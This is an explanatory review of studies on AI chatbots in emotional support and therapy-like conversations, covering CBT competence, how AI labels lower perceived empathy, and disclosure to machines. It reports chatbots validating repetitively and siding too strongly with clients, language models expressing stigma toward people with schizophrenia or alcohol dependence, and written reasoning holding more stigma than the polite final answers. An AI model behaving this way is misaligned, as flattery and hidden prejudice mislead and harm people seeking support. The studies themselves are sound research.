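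Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which goes up to 66 points. The chatbot scored at least 40, the threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human practitioners averaged 40.3 across 18 earlier studies that the researchers pooled, while the chatbot averaged 38.1 after an adjustment. When the researchers used only the six best human studies, they found no statistically significant difference between the humans and the chatbot.

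The chatbot did better than the human practitioners on general skills such as showing empathy, validating feelings and collaborating with the client. It did worse on skills specific to CBT: identifying the beliefs behind a problem, guiding clients to discover things for themselves and fitting the technique to the person. Suppose a student is sure that one stumble in a talk will make everyone think she is stupid. Telling her that many people feel this way validates her fear. A CBT therapist would also help her examine the belief, perhaps by asking what she thought of the last classmate who stumbled. To choose that question, the therapist has to know what she believes and what might change her mind.

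This looks like the same template spread over half an hour. The chatbot was good at responses that suit almost everyone but less reliable when a response had to depend on one person's answers. It also had a second model steering it towards the client's problem. Ordinary ChatGPT lacks this, so a general-purpose chatbot might explore even less.

Herbener stresses that the comparison with human practitioners is indirect. The practitioners had treated different clients, and different people had rated them. The chatbot's raters knew they were rating an AI, and they used a scale designed for recordings, where you can hear a person's voice. A good score also doesn't mean that the client gets better. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a research review, found 29 studies of counselling and treatment, but only four had investigated whether ChatGPT reduced people's mental health problems.

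Keeping to a method can be a weakness. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared language models with human peer counsellors in single CBT sessions and found that the models kept more closely to CBT than the peers, who drifted from it. Drifting lowers a counsellor's score on a CBT marking scale, but a counsellor who drops an exercise because the client has started to cry is doing the right thing. In a related study reported by The Debrief, peer counsellors and licensed psychologists examined 137 sessions with models instructed to act as therapists. They concluded that the models often gave generic, scripted advice and failed to take account of the user's circumstances.

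Users don't always see it that way. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants said that ChatGPT "adapts to the person", and another said that it seemed to model itself on them. Research described by USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, measured one kind of adaptation, linguistic entrainment, in which speakers gradually match each other's language. A language model did this notably less than either comparison group. The participants may have been noticing something else, such as a chatbot agreeing with their views or remembering details about them.

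### Clients who are hard to help

*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a harder test. Researchers often test a chatbot on another language model that plays the person in distress. These simulated clients explain their problem clearly, accept a new way of looking at it and cheer up within a few messages. Real people may answer "I don't know", reject every suggestion or avoid what is bothering them.

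Eight experienced counsellors therefore played difficult clients based on those they had met at work. Each talked to three of eight Chinese systems. Seven of the systems were specialised tools for emotional support, and the eighth was Doubao, a popular general-purpose assistant. In interviews afterwards, the counsellors described much the same template that Gueorguieva and colleagues had found in single replies. They said many systems offered brief empathy and then advice, without exploring the person's feelings or how the problem had come about. They also complained that systems validated repetitively and took the client's side too strongly. Doubao got the highest ratings overall, though with three counsellors per system the scores are only a rough guide.

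Yang and colleagues then built a simulated client that was reluctant, vague and easily upset, and used it to test 17 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Another model scored the conversations. Nearly every system did much worse with this client than with a cooperative one. The large general-purpose models held up better than the specialised ones, but even the best had trouble keeping the client engaged and improving their mood.

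The program's design partly determined the result on mood. At each turn, the program had a 30% chance of making the client feel worse or resist more, whatever the chatbot had just written. That is about six setbacks over 20 turns. Some real conversations go like that, but these built-in setbacks mean the scores can't show how often the models would fail with a real person.

### When a chatbot asks more

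Models ask few questions at least partly by default, and developers can change this with instructions. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* tested a model that was given a description of a therapist's role and examples of CBT techniques. One was the downward arrow, in which the therapist keeps asking what it would mean if a feared thought were true, until a deeper belief comes out. Compared with the same kind of model without these instructions, it asked more relevant questions, offered fewer solutions, and was better at drawing out the automatic thoughts behind a client's distress.

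More questions aren't always better, however. In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (Wester, Cox and colleagues, 2026), 18 university chaplains from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden used ChatGPT's tools to build chatbots for invented students, one of whom was grieving, and tried them out. Most concluded that the chatbots couldn't convey that anyone was listening. They found the replies overwhelming and too quick, and some of the questions too curious.

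When a student says that her mother died in March, a chaplain may say nothing for a while to give her room. A chatbot that instantly asks three questions about the mother explores the student's situation more than one that offers six coping strategies, but the student may not feel any better listened to.

The model with CBT instructions did somewhat better in this respect. When a client had trouble taking part, it could pause until they were ready instead of asking again. ChatGPT doesn't come with those instructions. Some regular users in Volpato and colleagues' study had learned to write their own, but a person who opens a chatbot for the first time after a death in the family probably won't.

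## What changes when people know the listener is an AI

Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad week knows that no person will read it. In the Toronto experiments, accurate labels narrowed ChatGPT's lead, but it was unclear from the results why. Researchers can isolate the label's effect on ratings by giving all participants AI-written replies and telling half of them that a person wrote the replies.

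### The same kind of reply under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, a set of nine studies with 6,282 participants. In Study 1a, they told some of the 725 participants that their partner was an AI and the others that it was another participant. Each person described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly wrote a reply. In fact, GPT-4 wrote every reply, with instructions to show understanding, shared feeling and care.

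People who thought a human had written to them rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than people who thought an AI had. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who believed the author was human would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Across the studies, replies labeled as human also left people with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect of the label appeared with replies of different lengths and delays, and with other language models.

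In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, Dora Zhao (2025), a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the first study using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 people in her analysis, the penalty was 0.47. The sample is too small to show that the penalty has grown, but it evidently didn't disappear with a newer model. Even so, people who knew that an AI had replied rated the reply above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average.

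### When better wording and the AI label cancel out

Because an AI wrote all of Rubin's replies, those studies can't show whether better wording makes up for the label. Yin, Jia and Wakslak had already varied both the source of the reply and its label in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). Participants recorded a description of a complicated situation in their lives. Some then received a reply from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and others received one from another participant, whom USC describes as untrained. The label attributed the reply to a human or to Bing Chat, sometimes falsely.

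cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course on experiments and statistics, reanalyses the study's open data for about 455 people. The AI label cost roughly the same number of points whoever had really written the reply. This makes it reasonable to add the two effects together and estimate how an openly labelled AI reply compares with an openly labelled human one.

| What participants rated, up to 7 points | Effect of an AI writing the reply | Effect of an AI label | Sum |
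|---|---|---|---|
| How heard they felt | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| How well the responder understood them | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| How connected they felt to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The sums are rough, and chance could account for any of them. They do agree with Ovsyannikova and colleagues' report that people in the study felt equally heard by the AI and the human when the labels were accurate. But in the Toronto experiments, ChatGPT kept part of its lead when raters knew the source. Yin's participants had told the responder about their own lives, which may have made them care more about who was answering.

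### Why care loses more than understanding

The AI label lowered ratings of connection about three times as much as ratings of accuracy. Rubin and colleagues tested for such a difference directly by having the model write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the replies that emphasised understanding almost the same under either label. Replies that emphasised shared feeling or concern seemed clearly more empathic when people thought a human had written them. Study 1b and Zhao's replication showed this difference between kinds of empathy, but Study 1a did not.

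A chatbot can tell the woman whose sister missed her birthday dinner, "You kept the evening free and she didn't even call," as accurately as a friend can. But "I hate that this happened to you" claims a feeling, and if the chatbot doesn't have that feeling, the sentence is only a polite phrase.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a weaker penalty. Participants rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half, but each participant saw a single label for everything they read. In the first experiment, the label made no significant difference, perhaps because 31% of participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions afterwards. In the second, the researchers repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. Texts with the AI label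 scored lower for quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and for emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41).

Festor and colleagues conclude that there is only limited evidence of a penalty, partly because they required a p-value below 0.01 rather than the more usual 0.05. In the second experiment, the label's effects on cognitive and motivational empathy had p-values of 0.04 and 0.012, which would have met the usual threshold. The participants were also reading advice meant for someone else, so they had less reason to mind whether the adviser cared.

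Telling people that support comes from an AI can also help. Raveendhran and Foulk had 600 people imagine being late for work and listen to a supervisor being rude about it. Everyone then heard the same recorded message of support, supposedly from a coworker or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about being judged and felt less stressed (2.97 against 3.39 out of 5). The researchers ran this experiment in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so participants' idea of an AI may have been quite different from today's.

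This result seems to contradict Rubin's, but both make sense if people assume that an AI has no feelings about them. Its sympathy then counts for less, and so does its disapproval. Someone who has just described a loss probably mostly wants sympathy, while someone who turned up late has a reason to be embarrassed in front of a coworker.

### Suspecting that a person used AI

In Rubin's studies, some people who were told their reply came from a human still suspected that an AI had helped. The more AI help they suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. The suspicion may have made the reply seem worse, or a reply that already felt canned may have made them suspicious. Zhao's smaller sample showed a link in the same direction, but it could easily have been due to chance.

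In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) avoided this ambiguity by randomly attributing medical advice to a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Compared with advice attributed to a human, participants rated advice attributed to an AI 0.27 standard deviations lower in empathy. They rated advice attributed to a human working with an AI almost as low, at 0.26 standard deviations below the human label.

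That is awkward for people who want to use a chatbot to write kinder messages. Daryl Cameron, a co-author of the study by Wenger and colleagues, suggests in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that someone too tired to write another condolence message could use AI as a guide. The message may well be better, but if the bereaved friend recognises the style, they may wonder how much of the sympathy came from the sender, and the better wording may no longer help. Using AI to practise before writing carries less of this risk, because the friend still reads the sender's own words.

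### Waiting for a human

Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one, and many chose to wait for the human. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), published by BFHU, a charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reports that people were willing to wait days or even weeks.

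Some participants chose to wait for a human to read what they had written, even though that person would not reply. Better wording can't explain that choice, because they would get no reply. They seem to have valued another person knowing what had happened to them.

How long someone can wait for a reply depends on the problem. A reply two weeks later may still be welcome to someone who wrote about an old quarrel with their father, but it is no use during a panic attack. The people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had often turned to AI because no person was available, so they may still strongly prefer humans.

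### The choice paradox

Wenger and colleagues found that participants usually chose a human but rated the AI replies higher, a pattern they call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The researchers never deceived participants about the source of the replies. In the first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and then picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they chose a listener for each of six experiences of their own, and the researchers had replies written for up to two of those experiences.

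| Study | Participants | Situations per person | Human writers | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 20 imagined | Undergraduate assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | 20 imagined | Undergraduate assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | 16 imagined | Selected amateurs and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | 6 real | People recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

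The ratings are for empathy, except in Study 1, where they combine empathy with questions such as how comforted the person felt.

Neither the preference for humans nor the AI's lead is very large. In Study 1, the average person took about 11 of 20 replies from the human deck. In Study 4, 48% of participants mostly chose humans, 26% mostly chose AI and 26% split their choices evenly. Curiosity may have hidden a stronger preference for humans, since someone with 20 choices can use a few to see what the AI writes. The AI's lead was much smaller against the selected writers in Study 3 than against the undergraduates, and a gap of 0.18 points gives people little reason to give up a listener they prefer.

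People can rationally choose one source and rate the other higher, because they choose before they have read anything. Their choice reflects whom they want to hear from and what they expect, while their rating reflects the response they read. If low expectations of AI were the main reason for avoiding it, regular users should choose it more often because they know what it can write. Cameron told Penn State that the researchers don't tend to see that pattern.

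### How choosing affects the ratings

Participants rated only the replies they had chosen. The analysis compared each person's ratings of AI replies with their ratings of human ones, so people who rate everything highly could not have caused the gap. But people may have brought different kinds of problems to each listener.

Suppose a woman rates any decent reply 5.5 when her problem is minor and 4.5 when it is serious, because no message helps much with a serious problem. If she takes eight serious problems and three minor ones to a human, and two serious problems and seven minor ones to an AI, the human's replies average 4.8 and the AI's average 5.3. The AI would lead by half a point, about twice the gap in Study 4, even though its replies were no better.

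Nothing shows that participants sorted their problems this sharply. Wenger and colleagues adjusted for factors they thought might distort the comparison, but could not adjust for reasons they hadn't measured. They also have no AI ratings from people who always chose a human. Of the 140 people who returned to rate replies in Study 4, only the 119 who had chosen both sources could be included in the comparison. People who always chose a human might have disliked the AI's replies, or they might have been the most pleasantly surprised by them.

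Only a study that randomly assigns people to listeners, including ones they wouldn't have chosen, can settle how much choosing the listener matters. Yin's study assigned replies at random and found that the AI's wording made people feel more heard, so that advantage is probably real. But when the replies were accurately labeled, people felt about as heard by the AI as by the human. The ratings in Wenger's studies may therefore overstate how well AI would do with people who had no choice of listener.

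### Does empathy need someone who feels?

Scholars were arguing about the value of artificial empathy before most of these results came out. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University and a co-author of Rubin's study, argues that empathy is valuable partly because it takes up people's limited time and emotional energy. A friend who spends an hour on your breakup is giving up something, which shows that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing and would answer anyone. If you know that, its reply can't show that you matter, however well it is written.

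*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2022) argues that a machine that can't feel lacks emotional empathy, however good its language becomes, because it may identify and describe a patient's fear but can't share it.

Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom argue in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) that an AI's expressions of empathy can be valuable even if the AI feels nothing. They start from the needs of the person in distress, who may feel comforted, validated or cared for because of what a reply expresses. People's empathy is limited, and they sometimes avoid giving it because it is tiring, so an AI can offer comfort when other people can't or won't.

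These arguments can all be partly right, because a reply can be comforting without being empathy in Montemayor's sense. Inzlicht and Perry wrote the review *AI-Generated Empathy* with two colleagues. It accepts that people rate AI-written replies higher than human ones, that these ratings fall when the replies are labeled as AI, and that people still prefer human empathy. Inzlicht and Perry can agree on all this and still disagree about how much an AI's sympathy is worth.

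Perry's argument makes the clearest predictions. If people value the fact that someone chose to spend time on them, an AI label should make a reply less valuable, especially when the reply expresses care. Rubin's studies found both effects. Some people's willingness to wait for a human just to read their story also supports the argument. But the AI replies still scored highly, so human care can't be the only thing people value in a supportive message.

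Some of the penalty may also come from a general distrust of AI, separate from any doubts about its empathy. In the medical study, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as it lowered ratings of empathy, even though medical advice can be reliable without anyone feeling anything. But general distrust doesn't easily explain why ratings of care and connection fell more than ratings of understanding and accuracy in the other studies.

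In all four of Wenger's studies, people found a reply more empathic when they thought more effort had gone into it, and this link was stronger for human replies. In Study 2, each extra point of rated effort went with an extra 1.00 point of rated empathy for a human and 0.59 for an AI. That fits Perry's view that a person's effort has a special meaning. But participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, which makes the evidence on effort harder to interpret.

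People asked how much effort the AI made may have answered as if it were a person, or they may have judged how carefully made the text looked. Text can look carefully made even when it took little effort to produce. Perry's argument is about what the writer gives up, and the question about effort didn't separate that from the quality of the text.

No label experiment can test Montemayor's argument, because a label changes only what people believe about the writer. If the public came to believe that chatbots had feelings, the label penalty might disappear without any change in the chatbots. Festor and colleagues nevertheless say their findings support the argument. They asked participants whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations, and those who had just read that the author was an AI had good reason to say no. When the researchers compared the texts by their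 real source, the human-written texts scored no higher on this question than GPT-4's.

Inzlicht and his co-authors can point to Yin's finding that AI replies made people feel more heard, although ratings collected straight after reading can't show a lasting benefit. The same study raises a problem for anyone who thinks that only the recipient's feelings matter. Since AI wording raised the ratings and a human label raised them further, the best way to make people feel heard would be to have an AI write the reply and falsely say a human wrote it. Defenders of artificial empathy can object that people have a right to know who is answering, or that they would be hurt to find out, but in making either objection they accept that the source matters as well as the words.

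A widow might be comforted by a beautiful letter from her husband's old employer, then learn a year later that a chatbot wrote it and nobody at the company read it. An experiment could measure her comfort and her later disappointment, but not whether she had been right to feel comforted. Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy, as the Association for Psychological Science reports. The letter seems to be a clear case of the thin kind. Desmond Ong, who worked on both Rubin's study and the joint review, adds that empathy between people also builds a relationship they can rely on later. If a person had written the letter, the widow might have phoned them in a bad week.

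Someone who opens ChatGPT usually hasn't been deceived in this way, and may not have a better listener. Wenger's participants could always choose a human, but Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. Perry's argument doesn't rule that out, because a chatbot's reply can be worth less than human care and still be better than nothing.

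## Whether people open up because a machine does not judge

Many people who confide in a chatbot say they do so because a machine won't judge them. To test whether that belief makes people more open, researchers have to vary what participants believe about the listener while keeping the conversation the same.

### An interviewer that might have been a puppet

For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads site Craigslist. Each was interviewed by a virtual human, an animated character on a screen that spoke, nodded and offered sympathy. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, then moved on to sleep and symptoms, and ended with pleasant topics, such as what the person was most proud of.

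The researchers told some participants that the character was a computer program. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In each group, some people talked to an automated version and others to one that a person was operating. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of believing someone was listening from the effect of someone actually listening.

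Only people's beliefs about what they were talking to made a difference. Those who thought it was a program reported less fear that the interviewer would think badly of them, with an average total of 16.5, compared with 18.6 for the others. They also did less to make themselves look good (56.3 compared with 59.8). The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its other statistics imply about 0.39.

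These scores come from questionnaires, so they measure how people felt, not what they revealed. The team's journal article on the experiment adds some evidence about behaviour. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an outside observer judged how willing participants were to answer sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their families. Those who believed no human was involved came across as more open. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025) reports that they were also more willing to show sadness, as measured by facial-expression software.

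The human in this experiment was a stranger watching from another room. One participant complained, "I wish you hadn't told me that other people were in the other room." People may dislike hidden observers for reasons that have little to do with judgement, so the result might not apply to a friend listening in person. The researchers also excluded some faulty sessions and people who didn't believe what they had been told, which left 154 of the 239. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

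Even without AI, people open up more when nobody sees them answer. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey method in which respondents write their answers on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. Respondents answer more honestly this way than when they have to tell the interviewer, even though the interviewer is present.

### Soldiers who told a virtual interviewer more than a form

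A paper form can't judge anyone either, so it is a useful comparison. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. They asked the Guard members about three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard.

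The soldiers answered questions about symptoms on the army's official health form, on an anonymous computer version, and aloud to a virtual interviewer. The official form goes into their military records and can affect future jobs and security clearances. The 24 soldiers in the analysis reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous version and 0.79 to the interviewer.

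However, the form asked for a yes or no, while the interviewer asked soldiers to describe "any times recently when you felt jumpy", which makes it easier to mention a symptom. In a second study, the researchers used the same wording for both and analysed answers from 126 serving soldiers and veterans. Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was clear only among the half with milder symptoms on a separate questionnaire, who reported 0.53 to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form.

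People disclosed less on the anonymous form than to the interviewer, which suggests that they did not open up only because nobody was judging them. Lucas and colleagues credit the rapport the interviewer built by nodding, asking follow-up questions and expressing sympathy. But participants always filled in the form first, and it may have reminded them of something they then mentioned aloud. Spoken answers also left more to interpretation. For example, the coders counted one person as avoiding reminders because he tried to leave early and not talk to "those people", which might be a symptom or ordinary dislike.

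Neither study included a human interviewer, so they can't show that soldiers would tell a machine more than they would tell a sympathetic doctor.

More recent evidence suggests that people want to feel understood as well as unjudged. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), people who saw generative AI as both clearly non-human and similar to themselves in structure had about 11 times the odds of deep disclosure, compared with a baseline group. The study is correlational, so people who had already confided a great deal may have come to see the AI as more like themselves.

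### When people would rather tell a doctor

An experiment from May 2026 found no sign that a chatbot makes people less inhibited. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same exchange, which began with the patient feeling cut off from friends and family and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The researchers told each participant, at random, that the other party was a doctor in the room, a doctor typing in a chat window, or an AI called MindGuideBot.

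| Imagined listener | How uninhibited people felt | How willing they were to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor in person | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Doctor by chat | 4.52 | 4.23 |
| Chatbot | 4.44 | 3.85 |

The differences in how uninhibited people felt could be due to chance. They were clearly more willing to disclose to a doctor in person than to the chatbot, by 0.59 standard deviations. According to the paper's abstract, they were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but the difference between the chatbot and a doctor over chat wasn't statistically significant.

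That second comparison is also hard to trust. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they had chatted with a machine. Those with the chatbot averaged 5.92 and those with the typing doctor averaged 5.12, which suggests that many in the doctor group also thought they were chatting with a machine.

Alsaad and colleagues suggest that distrust, privacy worries and a lack of authenticity put people off the chatbot, but they didn't measure any of these. A simpler explanation is that patients tell a doctor about hearing voices because a doctor can diagnose and treat them.

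An imagined consultation also leaves out most of the embarrassment of describing a humiliating problem to a doctor face to face. One of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed said that raising sexual anxiety with a counsellor would be "really, really embarrassing". The experiment may therefore overestimate what people would tell a doctor in person.

Gratch's participants were more at ease with a program than with an unseen stranger, while Alsaad's preferred a doctor in the room to a chatbot. These results are compatible because the two studies compared the machine with very different people. Whether people prefer to confide in a machine probably depends on who else they could tell and what that person could do for them.

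### What people expect from a human and from an AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 1,951 participants, who each recalled an emotional experience from the past month. They rated what it would be like to tell a human about it and to tell an AI, and said which they would choose. In the second and third studies, the human listener was a stranger.

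Participants responded to 14 statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers grouped the statements into emotional support, judgement, advice and confidentiality. The judgement statements covered worry about making a bad impression and feeling able to be honest about one's emotions.

On average, people expected a human to be more judgemental than an AI by 1.32 points, or 0.71 standard deviations. They also expected a human to be more supportive, by 0.79 points or 0.43 standard deviations. They thought an AI would be slightly more confidential and expected equally good advice from both.

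All four beliefs helped predict whom people chose. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each belief is related to the odds of choosing a human when the others stay the same. Their estimates amount to this formula:

odds of choosing a human = k × 3.25^S × 2.25^J × 1.40^A × 1.36^C

S is how much more supportive the person expects a human to be than an AI, J is how much less judgemental, A is how much better at advice and C is how much more confidential. The constant k is the odds of choosing a human for someone who expects no difference. Suppose a woman expects a human to be one unit more supportive but also one unit more judgemental, and no different in advice or confidentiality. Her odds of choosing a human are 3.25 / 2.25, or about 1.4, times those of someone who expects no difference. Expected support therefore had somewhat more weight per unit than expected judgement.

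The averages hide two groups with very different beliefs.

| Belief | People who chose AI | People who chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Human more judgemental by 1.93 | No clear difference |
| Emotional support | Human better by 0.10 | Human better by 2.24 |
| Advice | AI better by 0.63 | Human better by 1.26 |
| Confidentiality | AI better by 1.04 | Human better by 0.97 |

People who chose a human did not, on average, expect a human to be any more judgemental than an AI, so they weren't putting up with a greater risk of judgement. Those who chose an AI expected a human to be much more judgemental but hardly any more supportive.

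People might adjust their ratings to justify a choice they had already made. Participants chose before rating in the first study and rated first in the other two, but the results were similar. However, the researchers only measured these beliefs and didn't change them. Someone who simply likes AI may rate it well on everything, so the formula can't show that fear of judgement causes people to choose AI.

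About three-quarters of participants chose AI in the first study, 70% in the second and 63% in the third. But Wenger and colleagues had found that most people chose a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about judgement when they expect a live conversation than when they expect a single reply. The choice probably also depends on who the human is. In a separate month-long study in the same paper, where the question didn't specify a stranger, most people preferred to discuss personal matters with a human.

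### Getting the listener they hadn't chosen

Wenger's participants always got the listener they had picked, which made it hard to know how AI would do with people who had not picked it. In the second and third of the new studies, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to a human or an AI, regardless of their choice. Participants then exchanged typed messages with their listener for five minutes about the experience they had recalled.

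The AI was GPT-4o in the second study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third. The human listeners were other participants, given the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Everyone knew whether their partner was a human or an AI.

The assignment wasn't perfectly random. People who waited more than three minutes for a human partner went to the AI instead, and in one study the researchers had to rebalance the groups after a technical error. They also excluded many more human conversations than AI ones, because partners left, had technical problems or wrote too little. That probably made the human listeners look better than they were, though the researchers found similar results when they included everyone who had talked to their assigned partner.

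Among the 616 people who had chosen AI, those who got it gave much higher ratings than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy, 1.09 for enjoyment and 1.22 for satisfaction. Among the 328 who had chosen a human, the AI had no clear advantage in empathy or enjoyment and only a small one in satisfaction.

AI support was therefore clearly better only for people who had wanted it. But among people who had wanted a human, those who got GPT-4o or Claude instead were at least as satisfied as those who got a human stranger.

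Another language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the person had chosen an AI, so the replies don't explain the difference between the groups. The two groups evidently experienced similar replies differently.

This doesn't show that being allowed to choose makes AI support better. The researchers assigned the partner at random, but participants decided which one they wanted, and those who wanted an AI may enjoy talking to one. To measure the effect of choosing, researchers could let half the participants choose and assign the rest without asking.

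Participants wrote longer messages to the AI, averaging 28.7 words compared with 21.0 to a human. This fits the idea that people open up to machines, but longer messages aren't necessarily more intimate. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human listeners', and people may match the length of the messages they receive.

### How judgemental the human listeners turned out to be

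After the conversation, people rated the partner they had met. They found the human 1.23 points (1.02 standard deviations) less judgemental than they had expected, and the AI only 0.52 points less judgemental.

Much of the fear of human judgement was therefore mistaken, at least with these listeners. They were anonymous strangers with instructions to be kind, and a mother or an employer might react very differently. A stranger's disapproval also matters less, because there is no ongoing relationship to damage.

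People who had chosen to talk to a human and got one found that person 0.69 points less supportive than they had expected. The AI was 1.07 points more supportive than expected across everyone who talked to it.

Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that one experience of a listener makes people more likely to choose the same kind again.

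Most of the overall change came from the people who had talked to a human. Of those assigned to an AI, 67.7% had already chosen one before the conversation, so their preference hardly changed. Of those assigned to a human, 62.2% had originally wanted an AI, and talking with a kind stranger for five minutes reduced that share to 45.5%.

### Can a chatbot's replies be judgemental?

Someone who calls a chatbot nonjudgmental may mean that it forms no opinion of them, that its replies contain no disapproval, or that nobody they know will find out. One can be true without the others. For example, a doctor may privately disapprove of a patient's drinking but say nothing critical and keep the drinking confidential.

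Researchers can most easily check for judgement in a chatbot's replies. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave language models short descriptions of people with symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or with only everyday troubles. They then asked the models questions from a US survey of public attitudes, such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door to them.

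GPT-4o and models from Meta's Llama family, all of them now old, showed significant stigma, especially towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. Larger models weren't consistently better.

The questions were about a third person, so they don't show how a model would respond to users describing their own problems. GPT-4o might give an unfriendly answer about living next door to a man who drinks, but still reply kindly if the man himself wrote that he had started drinking in the mornings. This stigma could matter more when users ask about other people. A woman might ask whether to invite her brother, who has schizophrenia, to her wedding, and a prejudiced answer could persuade her not to.

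Moore and colleagues also cite a survey of US adults with diagnosed mental health conditions who had used language models. More than half of those who had used one for mental health support found it helpful, while 9% had encountered problems such as dismissive, incorrect or offensive statements. Users are therefore right that most replies aren't hostile, but some can still be hurtful.

A reply can be free of disapproval and still be a bad one. Moore and colleagues reviewed ten guidelines and manuals for treating mental illness. According to these, therapists should not stigmatise clients, but they should challenge some of their clients' thinking and avoid going along with delusions. For example, a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him needs a listener who doesn't despise him but also doesn't agree that he is being poisoned.

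### Does a chatbot form an opinion of its user?

Purohit and Heuer suggest that language models seem to offer what Rogers called unconditional positive regard. But one of their participants sometimes didn't want to type a thought because it felt stupid, then decided it didn't matter because "it's just AI". The participant sounds relieved that nobody is there, which isn't the same as feeling accepted.

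A language model can still produce an unfavourable assessment of someone and leave it out of its final answer. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) repeated Moore's test with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added conditions such as bipolar disorder and eating disorders. They had each model, usually in the role of an expert therapist, write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning contained substantially more stigma than the answers did.

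In one example, a model's response accepted a woman with depression marrying into the family because her condition "is treatable". The response was friendly, but its reasoning implies that someone with an incurable condition could be turned away. In another example, a model's response advised caution about a man whose only problems were occasional worry and poor sleep.

Sankar and colleagues work for BetterHelp, a company that sells therapy with human therapists, so they have a commercial interest in finding faults in AI. Their main measure also counted remarks that the raters considered only slightly stigmatising. None of the 49 examples that two clinical experts assessed for the final set of categories treated mental illness as a weakness, a moral failing or hopeless. These are probably among the judgements that ashamed people fear most, although the survey questions may have been unlikely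 to prompt them.

The written reasoning shows that a model can write something unflattering and still give a polite answer. It doesn't prove that the model holds an opinion, because models don't always reach their answers by the steps they write down, and no one knows whether anything in them resembles contempt.

Being judged hurts partly because the person judging you may treat you differently later. A chatbot without memory can't do that once the conversation ends, but one with memory can bring up an old confession months afterwards. People don't seem to find this off-putting. In *Tailored to you* (2026), memory made the model seem less creepy. Participants may also have shared more pieces of personal information with a model that remembered them, although they reported disclosing similar amounts with and without memory.

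### Who else can see the conversation

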